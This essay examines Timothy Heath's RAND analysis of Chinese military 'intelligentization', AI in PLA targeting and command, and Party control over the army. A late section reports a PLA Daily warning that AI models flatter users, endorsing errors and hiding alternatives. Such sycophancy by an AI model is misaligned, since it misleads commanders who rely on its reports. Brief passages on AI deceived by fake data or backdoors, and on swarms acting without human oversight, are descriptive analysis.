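# Timothy R. Heath on Chinese military doctrine and "intelligentized" warfare

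## Heath's sources and the place of intelligentization in China's military goals

Timothy R. Heath is a political scientist at RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, who studies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA is formally the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, and Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Party's Central Military Commission (CMC). Since the late 2010s, Chinese leaders and officers have written a good deal about "intelligentization" (智能化), meaning building artificial intelligence and related technologies into weapons, command and support across the force. They call the kind of war they expect to follow "intelligentized warfare". Heath has written little about military AI itself but a great deal about what Chinese leaders want their armed forces for, and his work on their goals makes him doubt whether the PLA can fight as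 its theorists describe.

USCC (2024), the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, reports that Heath has over fifteen years of experience researching Chinese military and political topics for the US government, speaks fluent Mandarin and has a doctorate from George Mason University. According to an older USCC biography, he was senior analyst in the China Strategic Focus Group of US Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, for five years before moving to RAND in October 2014.

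### Reading the Party's documents

Heath works by reading the Party's publications closely in Chinese. *China's Quest for Global Primacy* (Heath, Grossman and Clark, 2021), a RAND study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes this method most fully. The three give most weight to texts that the top leadership issues collectively: the report to the five-yearly Party Congress and the decisions of the plenary sessions in between. They also treat the top leader's speeches as authoritative, especially those to study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. Five-year plans show how officials mean to carry out the directives, white papers condense policy for the public, and articles by Chinese scholars and experts help to explain the reasoning. Heath used much the same material for *Lumbering toward the China Dream* (2025), a chapter he wrote alone for the National Bureau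 of Asian Research volume *The PLA in a Complex Security Environment*, along with the state news agency Xinhua and two newspapers, the *People's Daily* and the military's *PLA Daily*.

Chinese authorities often prescribe the exact phrase (*tifa*) that officials must use for a given directive, so a new phrase in a high-level text may well signal a new policy.

Heath and colleagues address the worry about using open sources to study a subject that any government would want to hide. First, they want to reconstruct how Chinese officials think, and the ideology and concepts those officials use are public. Second, the Party has strong reasons to publish its aims, since it must instruct millions of members and keep up public support. This second answer is stronger for goals than for capabilities, because a leadership can announce that it wants an AI-enabled force without disclosing how well the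 software performs.

### Three stages and four dates

Chinese planners describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization means equipping the force with modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and weapons. Informatization (信息化) means linking those weapons and units through sensors, data and communications networks. The third stage, intelligentization, adds AI.

In a coastal missile battery, for example, mechanization gives the crew longer-range missiles and trucks to carry them, so they can fire, move and fire again. They still shoot mainly at what their own radar can see. Informatization connects the battery to satellites, aircraft and other units, so the crew can fire at a ship that only a distant drone has spotted. But officers still have to sort the incoming reports and decide which ship to target. With intelligentization, software does part of that work by comparing the reports,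 separating probable warships from probable freighters, ranking the targets and proposing which launcher should fire at which. The commander may still make every final decision or leave some of them to the software.

In his report to the 19th Party Congress in 2017, Xi told the PLA to "basically complete" mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020. In the autumn of 2020, the leadership stopped treating the stages of modernization as sequential. Its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan, which Heath quotes, included "accelerating the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization." The next milestone was 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. The Party wants modernization to be basically complete by 2035 and wants a "world-class" military by mid-century.

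Chinese officials have not defined "world-class." Heath and colleagues take it to mean a force equal to that of the United States, or perhaps superior in some respects. They do not think it implies an American-style global presence, and they expect the PLA's ability to project combat power abroad to remain far more limited than the U.S. military's.

The meaning of the dates is disputed. William Burns, as CIA director, said that Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but added that this was not a decision to invade. Heath thinks the dates refer only to modernization deadlines, which the Party habitually ties to anniversaries for prestige. He recalls earlier reports of a secret plan to take Taiwan by 2020. That year was in fact a modernization target close to the Party's centenary in 2021, which the leadership marked with a lavish ceremony. The precedent is a good reason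 not to read a deadline as a date for war, but it does not show that Xi never asked for the capability to invade by 2027, which is all Burns claimed.

The stages overlap partly because each depends on the one before. Targeting software is useless to a battery that receives no data, and data is little help if the launcher breaks down on the road. A large force also modernizes unevenly, so one brigade may be testing AI tools while another waits for decent radios. China's 2019 defense white paper reflects this overlap. Its official English text, quoted by the American defense website War on the Rocks, describes war as moving "towards informationized warfare" and adds that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon." ("Informationized" and "intelligent" are alternative translations of informatized and intelligentized.) Chinese leaders still told the PLA to prepare for a local war under informatized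 conditions.

Analysts differ on how sharp a break the third stage would be. Heath and colleagues present it as a further evolution of informatization. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes an intensifying debate inside the PLA, where some argue the change could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops.

Xi has presented the two later stages, networks and AI, as parts of one task. On July 30, 2026, two days before the PLA's anniversary, he led a Politburo study session on defense modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the "network information system," in order "to gradually establish an intelligent military system." He urged the PLA to meet its 2027 goals, but Xinhua gave no date for the intelligent system, and "gradually"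 does not suggest that one is close. He also insisted on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and on continuing the fight against corruption.

### How far "doctrine" is the right word

Doctrine usually means an approved set of principles for how forces fight. China has published nothing on intelligentized warfare that quite fits that description.

China has no formal national defense strategy like the American one, so Heath and colleagues had to assemble one from several sources. The leadership issued a national security strategy in 2015, but outsiders know its contents only indirectly. Defense policy consists of a few sentences in Party Congress reports and white papers. Military strategy is based on the "military strategic guidelines," which cover how to build and use the force and which the CMC updates from time to time. These guidelines are the closest thing China has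 to top-level doctrine. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, notes in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* that the CMC has not made them public in recent years.

The textbook in Wuthnow's title is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which China's National Defense University revised in August 2020. It is a core text for senior officers, and foreign analysts often cite it. Wuthnow calls it doctrinal teaching material rather than "doctrine" per se. But he thinks its authors probably had access to the guidelines or other non-public documents, which makes the book a useful if indirect guide to what the leadership wants officers to learn.

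Comparing the new edition with that of 2017, Wuthnow found that intelligentization had moved from scattered references to something like a standing requirement. The postscript gives the shift in the form of warfare from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for the revision. Most of the chapters on the individual services now include intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. In the naval chapter, for example, a passage on research into "intelligentized equipment" replaced one on mechanized and informatized systems. The description of war itself is more cautious, referring to the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars," as though AI were changing the existing form of war from within. A new section covers wartime political work, the Party's efforts to keep troops loyal and control information, and includes the argument that enemy psychological warfare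 grows more intense under informatized and intelligentized conditions. Wuthnow did not regard the edition as a fundamental rethinking of Chinese strategy.

Articles by individual officers and scholars carry less authority than the textbook but supply most of the vivid predictions. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, quote one author who expects Star Wars to "become a reality." They warn that such writings are not authoritative, and that as of September 2021 the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise found no official definition of intelligentized warfare. It cites one that several Chinese researchers use, which is broad enough to cover almost any future war between advanced militaries: integrated war on land, at sea, in the air,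 in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive arenas, using intelligent weapons and associated methods, based on an "internet of things" information system.

Readers can easily give such articles more weight than they deserve. In an article on the future of air warfare in the armed forces' newspaper, one military author, Chai Shan, wrote that air warfare would become "inevitably intelligentized." The Washington Times (2026) wrongly described the article as an internal Chinese military report. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force think tank that translated it, saw in it "the imprimatur of orthodoxy." Publication in the CMC's own mouthpiece does give the article some authority, but an editor's approval carries much less authority than an order by the CMC.

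Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reports that new Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect in March 2026. They cover how the PLA manages military theory, what its theorists publish, and the procedure for publishing it. If the PLA enforces them, published articles should become a better sign of what the institution will accept, though perhaps a worse guide to disagreement among officers.

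China's leadership has plainly ordered intelligentization, and senior officers study it, but how an intelligentized force should fight remains vague. "Doctrine" is a convenient word for this mixture of guidance, teaching and speculation, as long as readers don't mistake the mixture for a manual.

### What Heath makes of the goals

Heath's writing on intelligentization is scattered, and some of it is co-written. RAND's *Timothy R. Heath — Publications* lists more than sixty titles from 2015 to 2026, and none is devoted to the subject. The only title that mentions AI, from 2025, is about whether adopting artificial general intelligence could start a civil war in America.

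Heath and colleagues discuss intelligentization directly in a few sentences of their 2021 study. They note that some Chinese sources use the term for an expected transformation in warfare, with more reliance on unmanned systems, autonomous decision-making and AI, and they cite a single 2019 article by Qi Jianguo for this description. They also include AI in the goals they attribute to Beijing, which are for the PLA to be the world's most technologically advanced military by mid-century and to fight as an integrated joint force that employs AI. They report that PLA experts want to "leapfrog" the United States with such technologies but disagree about how to do it. It would be a mistake to quote these goals as Chinese policy, because they are Heath and colleagues' own reconstruction, part of a strategy they call an "analytic construct" that involves some speculation.

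Heath wrote the 2025 chapter alone, and it uses the word "intelligentization" only once, in a quotation from the five-year plan. He does not comment on the term. He focuses on the larger program that the plan serves, the "China dream" of national revival by 2049, and mainly observes that the Party has set its goals "so vaguely" that one could count most of them as met. China has the world's second-largest economy. Its income per person reached $11,312 in 2020, just short of the World Bank's high-income line, and its military has modernized remarkably. Unification with Taiwan is the major exception, but Xi still called the Party's record "great and glorious" at its centenary in 2021. If Heath is right, the leadership's main task is now to preserve what it has, which gives it little reason to risk a war.

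Heath makes this point about national goals in general and does not discuss AI, but it seems to apply there too. A military can always claim progress toward an "intelligent military system" when nobody has published a test for whether it has built one.

Heath concludes from the same reading that the PLA has a limited role through 2049, consisting of modernization, deterrence and "non-war missions," which range from naval diplomacy and disaster relief to coercion that stops short of combat. Part of his evidence is a change in official wording, which since 2019 has assigned the military to provide "strategic support" for national goals. In 2021 Heath and colleagues called this a slight modification of the PLA's existing missions. By 2025 Heath was calling it a downgrade, from leading the national security effort to supporting it, and he cited the civilian-led National Security Commission as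 further evidence. The wording had not changed since 2021, and Xi had set up the commission in 2013, so the stronger conclusion owes more to interpretation than to new facts.

Other analysts at RAND give military AI a larger place in Beijing's plans than Heath does. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe intelligentization as a top priority for Xi. They write that the PLA considers it essential to its goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century. This is compatible with Heath's account, since leaders can want a very advanced force chiefly to deter others. Xi's July 2026 remarks to the Politburo are a little harder to reconcile with that account. Xinhua reported him saying that combat capability remains the ultimate objective of military modernization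 and the standard for judging it. But Heath had already written in NBR's volume that Xi's calls for combat readiness do not differ significantly from those of earlier leaders, and that Xi had never told the country to prepare for war with the United States or Taiwan.

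## What Chinese strategists expect AI to change in command and combat

Chinese military writers see modern war as a contest between networks of sensors, command posts and weapons. In their view, a side wins by paralyzing the enemy's network, without having to destroy its army piece by piece. This idea, known as systems warfare, explains most of what they hope to get from AI. *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the PLA's study of American campaigns, especially the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo war. Heath wrote this RAND report with seven others, so its statements about AI are not his alone.

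None of the chapters in Cozad and colleagues' report is about AI, but they write that the PLA expects information technology and networked forces to dominate the battlefield, with growing help from automation and AI. They also quote a 2015 book by Wang Yongnan, a Chinese authority on systems warfare, who imagined a commander proposing several plans and a computer quickly simulating each to find the best. In his account, AI was one aid alongside databases, expert systems and virtual reality. When Cozad and colleagues finished their research in December 2021, they considered such tools well beyond the PLA. Their evidence for this is thin. It comes from another 2015 book, whose authors conceded that ground units struggled to identify the key points in an enemy's network.

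Heath also wrote RAND's *The Return of Great Power War* (2022) with Kristen Gunness and Tristan Finazzo. It presents two scenarios of a long, worldwide conflict between the United States and China. None of the key findings RAND lists for it concerns AI.

### Why speed matters

A 2013 textbook published by China's National Defense University gave Chinese officers a concrete standard of speed by listing how long American forces took to strike a target after detecting it. Cozad and colleagues reproduce the figures: three days in the Gulf War, 101 minutes in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 12 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and about three minutes in Libya in 2011.

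By this count the cycle became 1,440 times shorter in twenty years. The comparison is rough, because the wars differed greatly in size and the RAND team does not say how the textbook's editors measured the times. American forces made these gains before the current generation of AI, using better sensors, data links and guided weapons. If a single strike already takes three minutes, AI can't shorten it much further. It could save a great deal of time when hundreds of targets appear at once and there are too few officers to sort them.

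Time matters partly because targets move. A warship doing 30 knots covers more than 90 kilometers in 101 minutes but less than three kilometers in three minutes, so a slow attacker may well fire at a position the ship has already left.

Networks also recover from damage. According to Cozad and colleagues, the PLA wants to be able to replace a unit lost in battle by reassigning another to its job, and a capable enemy would do the same. If the enemy needs six hours to replace a radar, an attacker who takes a day to find and hit each one will never bring the network down, but one who takes an hour could knock out six before the first is working again.

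This speed is wasted if commanders strike the wrong targets. Chinese theorists of "target-centric warfare" want commanders to pick the few targets that matter most, assemble a small force suited to each, check the damage and strike again if necessary. One of them, Dong Lianshan, tells planners to prioritize the enemy's information systems, an approach he calls cheap and effective. Cozad and colleagues doubt that attacking those systems would be cheap or easy.

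### From sensor to strike and back

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain." Chinese authors also borrow an American term, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), for the cycle that each side tries to complete faster than the other.

AI could enter this cycle at several points. In the coastal missile battery described earlier, the software would first have to work out which incoming reports concern the same ship. After ranking the targets, it could offer the commander, say, three plans, each with the expected damage and the number of missiles it would use. The commander picks one and the crew fires. A drone then photographs the result, and the software can use the pictures to drop the ship from the list or recommend a second strike.

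Most of the time saved would come from the middle of this sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gathering the reports takes five minutes, sorting them 40, drawing up plans 30, the commander's approval 15 and the missile's flight 10, for a total of 100 minutes. If software cuts the sorting and planning from 70 minutes to two, the total falls to 32, and the commander's 15 minutes become almost half of it. Anything that slows approval, such as having to consult a unit's Party committee, lengthens the cycle by a larger proportion as the other steps get faster.

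Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of work in more than 100 Chinese articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 academic journals and in military and state media. Some of the journals belong to PLA institutions, and PLA researchers often publish in the others. The RAND team found research on almost every step. Some engineers are trying to recognize enemy jamming or tell what an enemy radar is doing, while others work on tracking ships and sharpening underwater images. One group at the Air Force Engineering University tried to predict an unmanned aircraft's mission, since a defender who mistakes a decoy for an attack drone will waste a missile on it.

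This is good evidence of what PLA researchers are working on, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA can do. Wang and colleagues sometimes had only an article's abstract, and they could not judge which articles were important. They found that PLA publications discussed using AI to speed up the OODA loop only as a concept, with no concrete applications or publicized results.

Chinese strategists also doubt that AI can speed up every step equally. Existing systems suit the early work of finding and identifying targets. Choosing what to do in a confused battle is harder, because the software needs a dependable model of how the physical world works, what causes what, and which risks are acceptable. Wang and colleagues thought simple, unambiguous targeting decisions were already feasible to automate, but that these harder decisions would require a major advance in AI. That judgment dates from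 late 2025, and general AI models have improved quickly since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

Chinese authors expect AI to change who or what does the fighting, as well as to speed up existing operations. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, describes large groups of cheap drones, vehicles and underwater craft that divide the work among themselves and attack from many directions at once, aiming to give the defender more targets than it can shoot down. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to equal crewed ones in number and eventually become the "main actors" in war. Engineers are still working on how members of a swarm avoid colliding, keep formation and decide which of them attacks which target. Wang and colleagues concluded that swarms were still under development, though the PLA seems to expect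 swarms to fight each other.

Faster fighting uses up ammunition, fuel and spare parts more quickly. Tang Xueqin and colleagues at the engineering university of the PLA's Joint Logistic Support Force argue that the speed of supply is a critical bottleneck for rapid, large-scale strikes. Chinese authors therefore want AI to forecast how much fuel aircraft will need, predict when equipment will fail and redirect deliveries as a battle changes. Chinese media cover these uses in more detail than combat uses.

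### How much the software would decide

Human-machine decision-making divides the work of reaching a decision between people and software. Depending on the split, a commander may keep nearly all the power or almost none.

In the missile battery, AI that advises would rank the ships and suggest a launcher, but an officer would have to order the attack. AI that acts under supervision would assign the launchers and start the attack itself, within preset limits, while an officer watched and could stop it. AI that acts alone would choose and attack targets with nobody able to intervene.

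Chinese authors generally favor AI that advises commanders rather than making decisions for them. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American study for CNA (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), examined articles by Chinese writers and found that most described intelligentized warfare as a combination of human and machine intelligence. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College says people should stay in charge because an AI model can't take responsibility for what it does. He wants its users to ask the right questions, understand its limits and settle who is accountable. Beijing has also repeatedly said that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions, according to the *South China Morning Post* report *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026).

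Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defense brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, go further and propose a system that resembles a taxi app. Planners would publish a live list of targets instead of matching a weapon to each one in advance. Software would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain "autonomously." Gao and Chen call this a decision-support system, but a system that assigns strikes itself does more than advise. In the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, Gao and Chen do not say whether or when an officer approves each attack.

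Swarms also create pressure for more autonomy, because no one can steer hundreds of aircraft individually. Chinese researchers discuss various degrees of human control over swarms, and Wang and colleagues think the battles they envisage would require machines to coordinate without continuous human oversight. An officer could still choose the area and the kinds of target beforehand. But if jamming cuts the link, the swarm must either break off or continue alone, so a force that planned to supervise its swarm may end up with a fully autonomous one.

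Beijing's principle allows very different degrees of human control. A commander who approves a list of fifty targets and lets software do the rest has made a human decision, and so has one who approves each missile.

### Doubts inside China

Chinese experts have been skeptical about military AI for some time. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines their doubts. Many of the writers Wang and colleagues reviewed also worry about whether the PLA has the data, networks and people to make AI work.

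The most basic problem is a lack of data. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and software meant for real combat needs data that resembles it. The shortage is especially bad in complex air combat and underwater, where sensors are limited. Chinese researchers suggest collecting more data, agreeing on common ways to measure it, using models that can learn from fewer examples, and generating artificial data by simulation. Simulation is cheap, but a simulated American pilot can only behave as Chinese programmers think a real one would.

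The PLA may struggle to combine even the data it has. In his 2015 book, quoted by Cozad and colleagues, Dong complained of incompatible systems, with "everyone going it alone, everyone taking just what they need." A decade later, Chinese researchers were still writing about how to integrate data from different sources.

Networks are another weak point. PLA journals publish a lot of research on bandwidth, delays, interference and broken connections, although authors writing for a wider audience mostly avoid the subject. Chinese theory holds that the best way to defeat a modern force is to attack its information systems. By that logic, a PLA that depends more on AI gives its enemy more to attack. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University worry about strikes on computing centers and power plants, and other authors discuss hidden backdoors and malicious code.

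Some PLA analysts warn that an enemy could also leave the network running and use fake signals, maps and videos to deceive Chinese AI. They think AI might only "change the nature of the fog of war," the uncertainty that commanders always face.

The PLA has a slogan, the "Five Incapables," for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA might use more advanced AI to make up for these failings. But an officer who can't judge a situation may not notice when the software gets it wrong. Chinese scholars add that AI makes mistakes no human would make, which users may miss because they can't imagine them. They propose standard AI courses, libraries of worked examples and more practice with the systems.

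On June 9, 2026, Liu reports, the *PLA Daily* warned that AI models may endorse even blatant errors to suit a user's preferences. The article called this a "severe threat" to military operations and blamed training methods and human feedback. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, and if people give higher marks to answers they already agree with, the model learns to agree with users.

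The *PLA Daily* article warned that a flattering model could trap users in "information cocoons," hide alternatives and lead to tactical or strategic miscalculation. If a commander were convinced that the enemy would land in the north, for example, such a model would play up the reports that pointed north and play down the rest. The commander would then have what looked like independent confirmation of his guess. The article also described generative AI as moving rapidly into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, so its author evidently did not think the problem was far off.

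PLA authors had used "information cocoons" before to warn that algorithms might keep users from seeing other sources and explanations. The newer warning is more awkward for designers, because some Chinese researchers want software to adapt its recommendations to each user. This can be helpful, since a logistics officer and a pilot need different information. But the more data a program has on a user's preferences, the more easily it can produce recommendations he wants to hear.

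Chinese military writings differ in how much they discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, drew on about 370 military theory articles published by the *PLA Daily* in 2023 for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* He found that their authors acknowledged the risks of losing human control and of unintended escalation. Wang and colleagues found relatively little about either risk in their later, more technical collection. They could not tell whether this limited discussion reflected a lack of interest, secrecy or a belief that civilians should deal with such questions. Much of the difference may arise because engineers writing about radar have less reason than theorists to discuss escalation.

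They also found no PLA articles specifically about making AI politically reliable. Civilian authorities in China already regulate AI-generated content and penalize output that defames the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it adopts will meet the Party's political requirements. The Party does not make the same assumption about its officers, whose loyalty is one of Xi's biggest worries, according to Cozad and colleagues.

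## Heath's argument that political control limits how the PLA can fight

In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, a RAND paper, Heath (2025) argues that the PLA may fight much worse than its weapons suggest, because the Party built it mainly to keep itself in power. He argues that forces built for this purpose fight worse against trained foreign armies, and that modernization has not changed the PLA's purpose. He therefore considers China's advanced weapons weak evidence that it could win a war with them. The paper is about people and institutions, and its main text does not mention AI.

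Tirk (2026) disputes most of this argument in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. Tirk, a researcher at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, responds to several skeptics but cites Heath's paper on many of the disputed points.

### Political and warfighting militaries

A year after the RAND paper, Heath (2026) distinguished political militaries from warfighting ones in the Lawfare article *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*. A political military puts domestic stability and the regime's security first. Its rulers choose commanders for loyalty, indoctrinate the troops, and split or centralize command so that no officer can easily mount a coup. A warfighting military exists mainly to defeat trained foreign armies, so it promotes on merit and trains hard under realistic conditions. Heath cites the United States and Israel as having warfighting militaries,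 and classifies the militaries of China, Russia, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and most other countries as political.

Political militaries may own excellent equipment, but Heath thinks they use it badly because political controls hinder the close coordination that modern strikes require among ships, aircraft, sensors and supply units. Guerrillas need far less coordination, and Heath accepts that zeal helped the Viet Cong and Mao's Red Army.

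The German and Soviet armies of the Second World War are harder for Heath to explain, because both were heavily indoctrinated conventional forces that fought well. He replies that the Germans owed their skill to a professional tradition older than the Nazis, and that their elite regular units fought about as well as the most ideological units of the Waffen-SS. Stalin had purged most of the Soviet army's professional leaders, and it lost two million men after the Germans invaded in 1941. When divided command began to hurt the army in battle, Stalin demoted the commissars and gave commanders sole authority. Heath says the army fought better after 1942. He names Japan's army as a third example but barely discusses it.

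These answers support Heath's view of divided command but make his two categories less distinct. The German case suggests that indoctrination does limited harm to an army that is already professional. The Soviet case shows that a dictator can drop dual command without losing control of his troops. Xi could in principle do the same, but Stalin had years and a vast territory to learn from defeat, and Xi might have neither in a war over Taiwan. It seems better to treat "political" and "warfighting" as two ends of a scale.

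### Keeping the Party in power

The best evidence for the PLA's first task is the Party's own description of it. The PLA's "historic missions" are four official statements of what the armed forces are for in a given period. Heath (2024), in *The Historic Missions of the People's Liberation Army under Xi Jinping*, compares the versions of 2004, 2014 and 2017. All three begin with the Party's hold on power. (In Lawfare he quotes the 2014 wording, "resolutely uphold," as if it were current. The 2017 version asks for "strategic support for consolidating" the Party's position, but the order is the same.)

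The PLA's history also fits this argument. Troops stopped the factional fighting of the Cultural Revolution in the 1960s and crushed the student-led protests of 1989. Heath argues that in the decades after Mao, leaders put up with a corrupt and poorly prepared army because it did this job reliably. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study for the German institute SWP, Wirth (2025) likewise finds that the demand for loyalty to the Party dominates defense policy and permeates the PLA's culture.

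Tirk accepts that the PLA serves the Party but says that suppressing unrest is now mainly the job of the People's Armed Police, a large paramilitary force. In 2018 the Party removed the civilian government from the force's chain of command, so the force now answers only to the central Party leadership. Its officers later joined the police on the front lines of the Hong Kong protests. The PLA might still have to step in if these forces failed, and Tirk concedes that some PLA units, such as the Hong Kong garrison, still support internal security.

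Heath argues that the Party now stays in power largely by meeting public expectations. The PLA helps by protecting trade and Chinese workers abroad, rescuing flood victims, and giving people parades and aircraft carriers to be proud of. He does not think it is mainly preparing for another Tiananmen. The armed police also cannot remove the danger that the army itself might turn on the Party, so the Party would want commissars even if soldiers never faced a crowd again.

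Heath is right that the PLA's ultimate purpose is to protect the party, but this is a poor guide to its daily work, which can still be mostly preparation for combat. Tirk points to seven tasks in the 2019 defense white paper, starting with defending territory, maintaining combat readiness and training realistically. Heath's 2024 article reports the same seven tasks and a defense ministry spokesman's explanation that the PLA carries out its four missions through them.

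Heath (2025), in *China's National Security*, goes further and ranks non-war tasks above combat readiness, though he accepts that the PLA must be able to win if war comes. The ranking is his inference, and for the key sentence he cites his own RAND paper. But a Chinese military textbook that he quotes in the same article calls winning wars the "core" of the PLA's duty.

### Commissars and committees

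A political commissar is an officer who specializes in politics and ideology and has the same authority as the unit's commander. A Party committee of the unit's leading officers decides all important matters. Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, explains that a standing committee of five or six members handles day-to-day matters, typically with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy.

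*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), published by the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), describes how a plan is approved in this system. The staff write the plan, the Party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it on the Party's behalf, and the commander gives final approval. In an American unit, the staff write the plan and the commander approves it.

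Heath reports that commanders have also asked committees whether a malfunctioning submarine should surface and whether a ship should rescue stranded fishermen, decisions an outsider might expect a captain to make alone. The Chinese navy has treated long submarine voyages as especially sensitive. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command*, in 1989 a base commander headed a temporary Party committee aboard the first Chinese nuclear submarine to train beyond the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

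None of these examples comes from combat, and the rules let a commander act alone in an emergency, though he must report to the committee afterwards. Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, finds this logical but warns that the definition of an emergency can be too vague. A captain with missiles coming at his ship would surely qualify. A captain who sees a brief chance to attack might be less sure that he does, and he knows that the committee will review his decision and that the commissar reports on his loyalty. His hesitation is probably a greater danger than a committee meeting in the middle of a battle.

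Heath also doubts that commissars are competent. He cites Chinese media reports that some don't know how to issue commands and that others aren't fit enough for the front. Tirk replies that political officers on submarines must earn the same military qualifications as their colleagues, and that army company commanders often swap roles with their political officers in exercises. Lim adds that during a 1988 clash with Vietnam at Johnson South Reef, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain and directed the fighting.

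Better training makes a veto out of ignorance less likely, but two competent officers can still disagree. Tirk says regulations give each officer his own area to decide. Lim says some scholars think commanders dominate in practice, though the evidence is uncertain. Lim also partly defends shared command, because most military decisions aren't urgent and a second opinion may catch mistakes. T2COM credits the system with cohesion and quick attention to soldiers' problems, but lists slow decisions and conflicts of authority among its weaknesses.

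Heath bases his general claim that political control harms performance on a study by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt of wars between states from 1967 to 1999. He takes from it that the more a military guards against coups, the worse it tends to fight. His premise is sound about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows its size, and a tendency across many countries can't show how much time a Chinese brigade would lose.

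### Six areas of comparison

Heath compares the PLA with both kinds of military in six areas. He classes it as the political kind in five of them and as both kinds in armaments.

| Area | Political military | Warfighting military | Heath's evidence on the PLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Loyalty, with corruption as its price | Competence and merit | Commissars and Party committees manage promotions; some units falsify training records |
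| Command | Central control | Delegated authority | Joint command reforms began more than a decade after Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, ordered a joint force |
| Training | Indoctrination and displays | Realistic combat training | Up to 40 percent of training time goes to politics; many exercises follow a script |
| Research | Ideology and politics | Combat operations | A third to a half of the Academy of Military Sciences' output is political |
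| Operations | Non-war missions | Combat missions | The PLA has avoided combat since 1979 |
| Armaments | Prestige and non-war uses | Use in combat | Aircraft carriers suit the first, anti-ship missiles the second |

Heath's paper originally gave the 40 percent figure in one place and "one-fourth to one-third" in another, citing *The Economist*. In March 2025 RAND cited the PLA's own regulations instead and made both passages read "up to 40 percent." According to the new note, 40 percent applies to enlistees, while other units must spend 20 to 30 percent. Tirk says the figure comes from a source on initial enlisted training and shouldn't be applied hastily to the rest of the force. In his Lawfare article, published ten months after the correction, Heath still writes that military personnel spend "up to 40 percent" and doesn't mention the lower range.

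In a five-day training week, 40 percent is two days, and 20 to 30 percent is one to one and a half days. Even the lower figure is a lot of time for a pilot or radar operator to spend on political training, though not all of it is wasted. Tirk says the PLA also uses this training to work on the "Five Incapables," the command failings it criticizes in its own officers.

The research figure is harder to check because Heath doesn't say how many works he reviewed or from which years, and his footnote leads to a web page for a single journal. The Academy of Military Sciences is also only one part of the PLA's research system. Wang and colleagues found many military engineers writing about radar, drones and jamming.

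The evidence on operations is even weaker, because any country that stays out of wars would fail Heath's test, however well its soldiers trained. The PLA has also seen some combat, including the frigate *Yingtan*'s clash with Vietnamese forces in 1988.

### What the modernization is for

China's official defense budget rose from about $22 billion in 2003 to $231 billion in 2024, although its leaders kept saying that the risk of a major war was low. Heath calls this a paradox and argues that modernization serves Party rule. In his view, new ships and aircraft deter enemies and impress citizens, and much of the equipment is useful for peacetime missions. Many analysts attribute the buildup to Taiwan, but Heath disagrees because the Party has thrived for more than 70 years without the island, its leaders have not tried to rouse the public for war, and the PLA has made "little to no preparation"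 for one.

Tirk's evidence is strongest on preparation, and the claim of "little to no preparation" is untenable. The army's training center at Zhurihe has a mock-up of Taiwan's Presidential Office Building, and an air force range has a replica of a Taiwanese air base. Chinese military publishers have issued works on island landings, the seizure of ports and the military geography of the Taiwan Strait. Heath is right that China has not built a large fleet of dedicated landing ships. But the PLA has practiced carrying troops on civilian ferries since 2020 and is buying special barges to land follow-on forces once it holds a beach.

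Heath had made a narrower claim to a congressional commission in June 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* quotes him as seeing "ample evidence" that the PLA was improving its preparedness but little evidence that the leadership intended to fight soon. A replica of a government building does not disprove that, because armies prepare for many wars that their leaders never start.

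Tirk also argues that the 2027 and 2035 modernization goals make sense only for war. Tirk says the 2027 goals include being able to take Taiwan even if the United States intervenes, and the 2035 goals include using AI to process large amounts of data and speed up decisions. Such abilities are of little use against protesters. But they do serve deterrence, which Heath counts among the PLA's chief duties, so the goals are compatible with both accounts.

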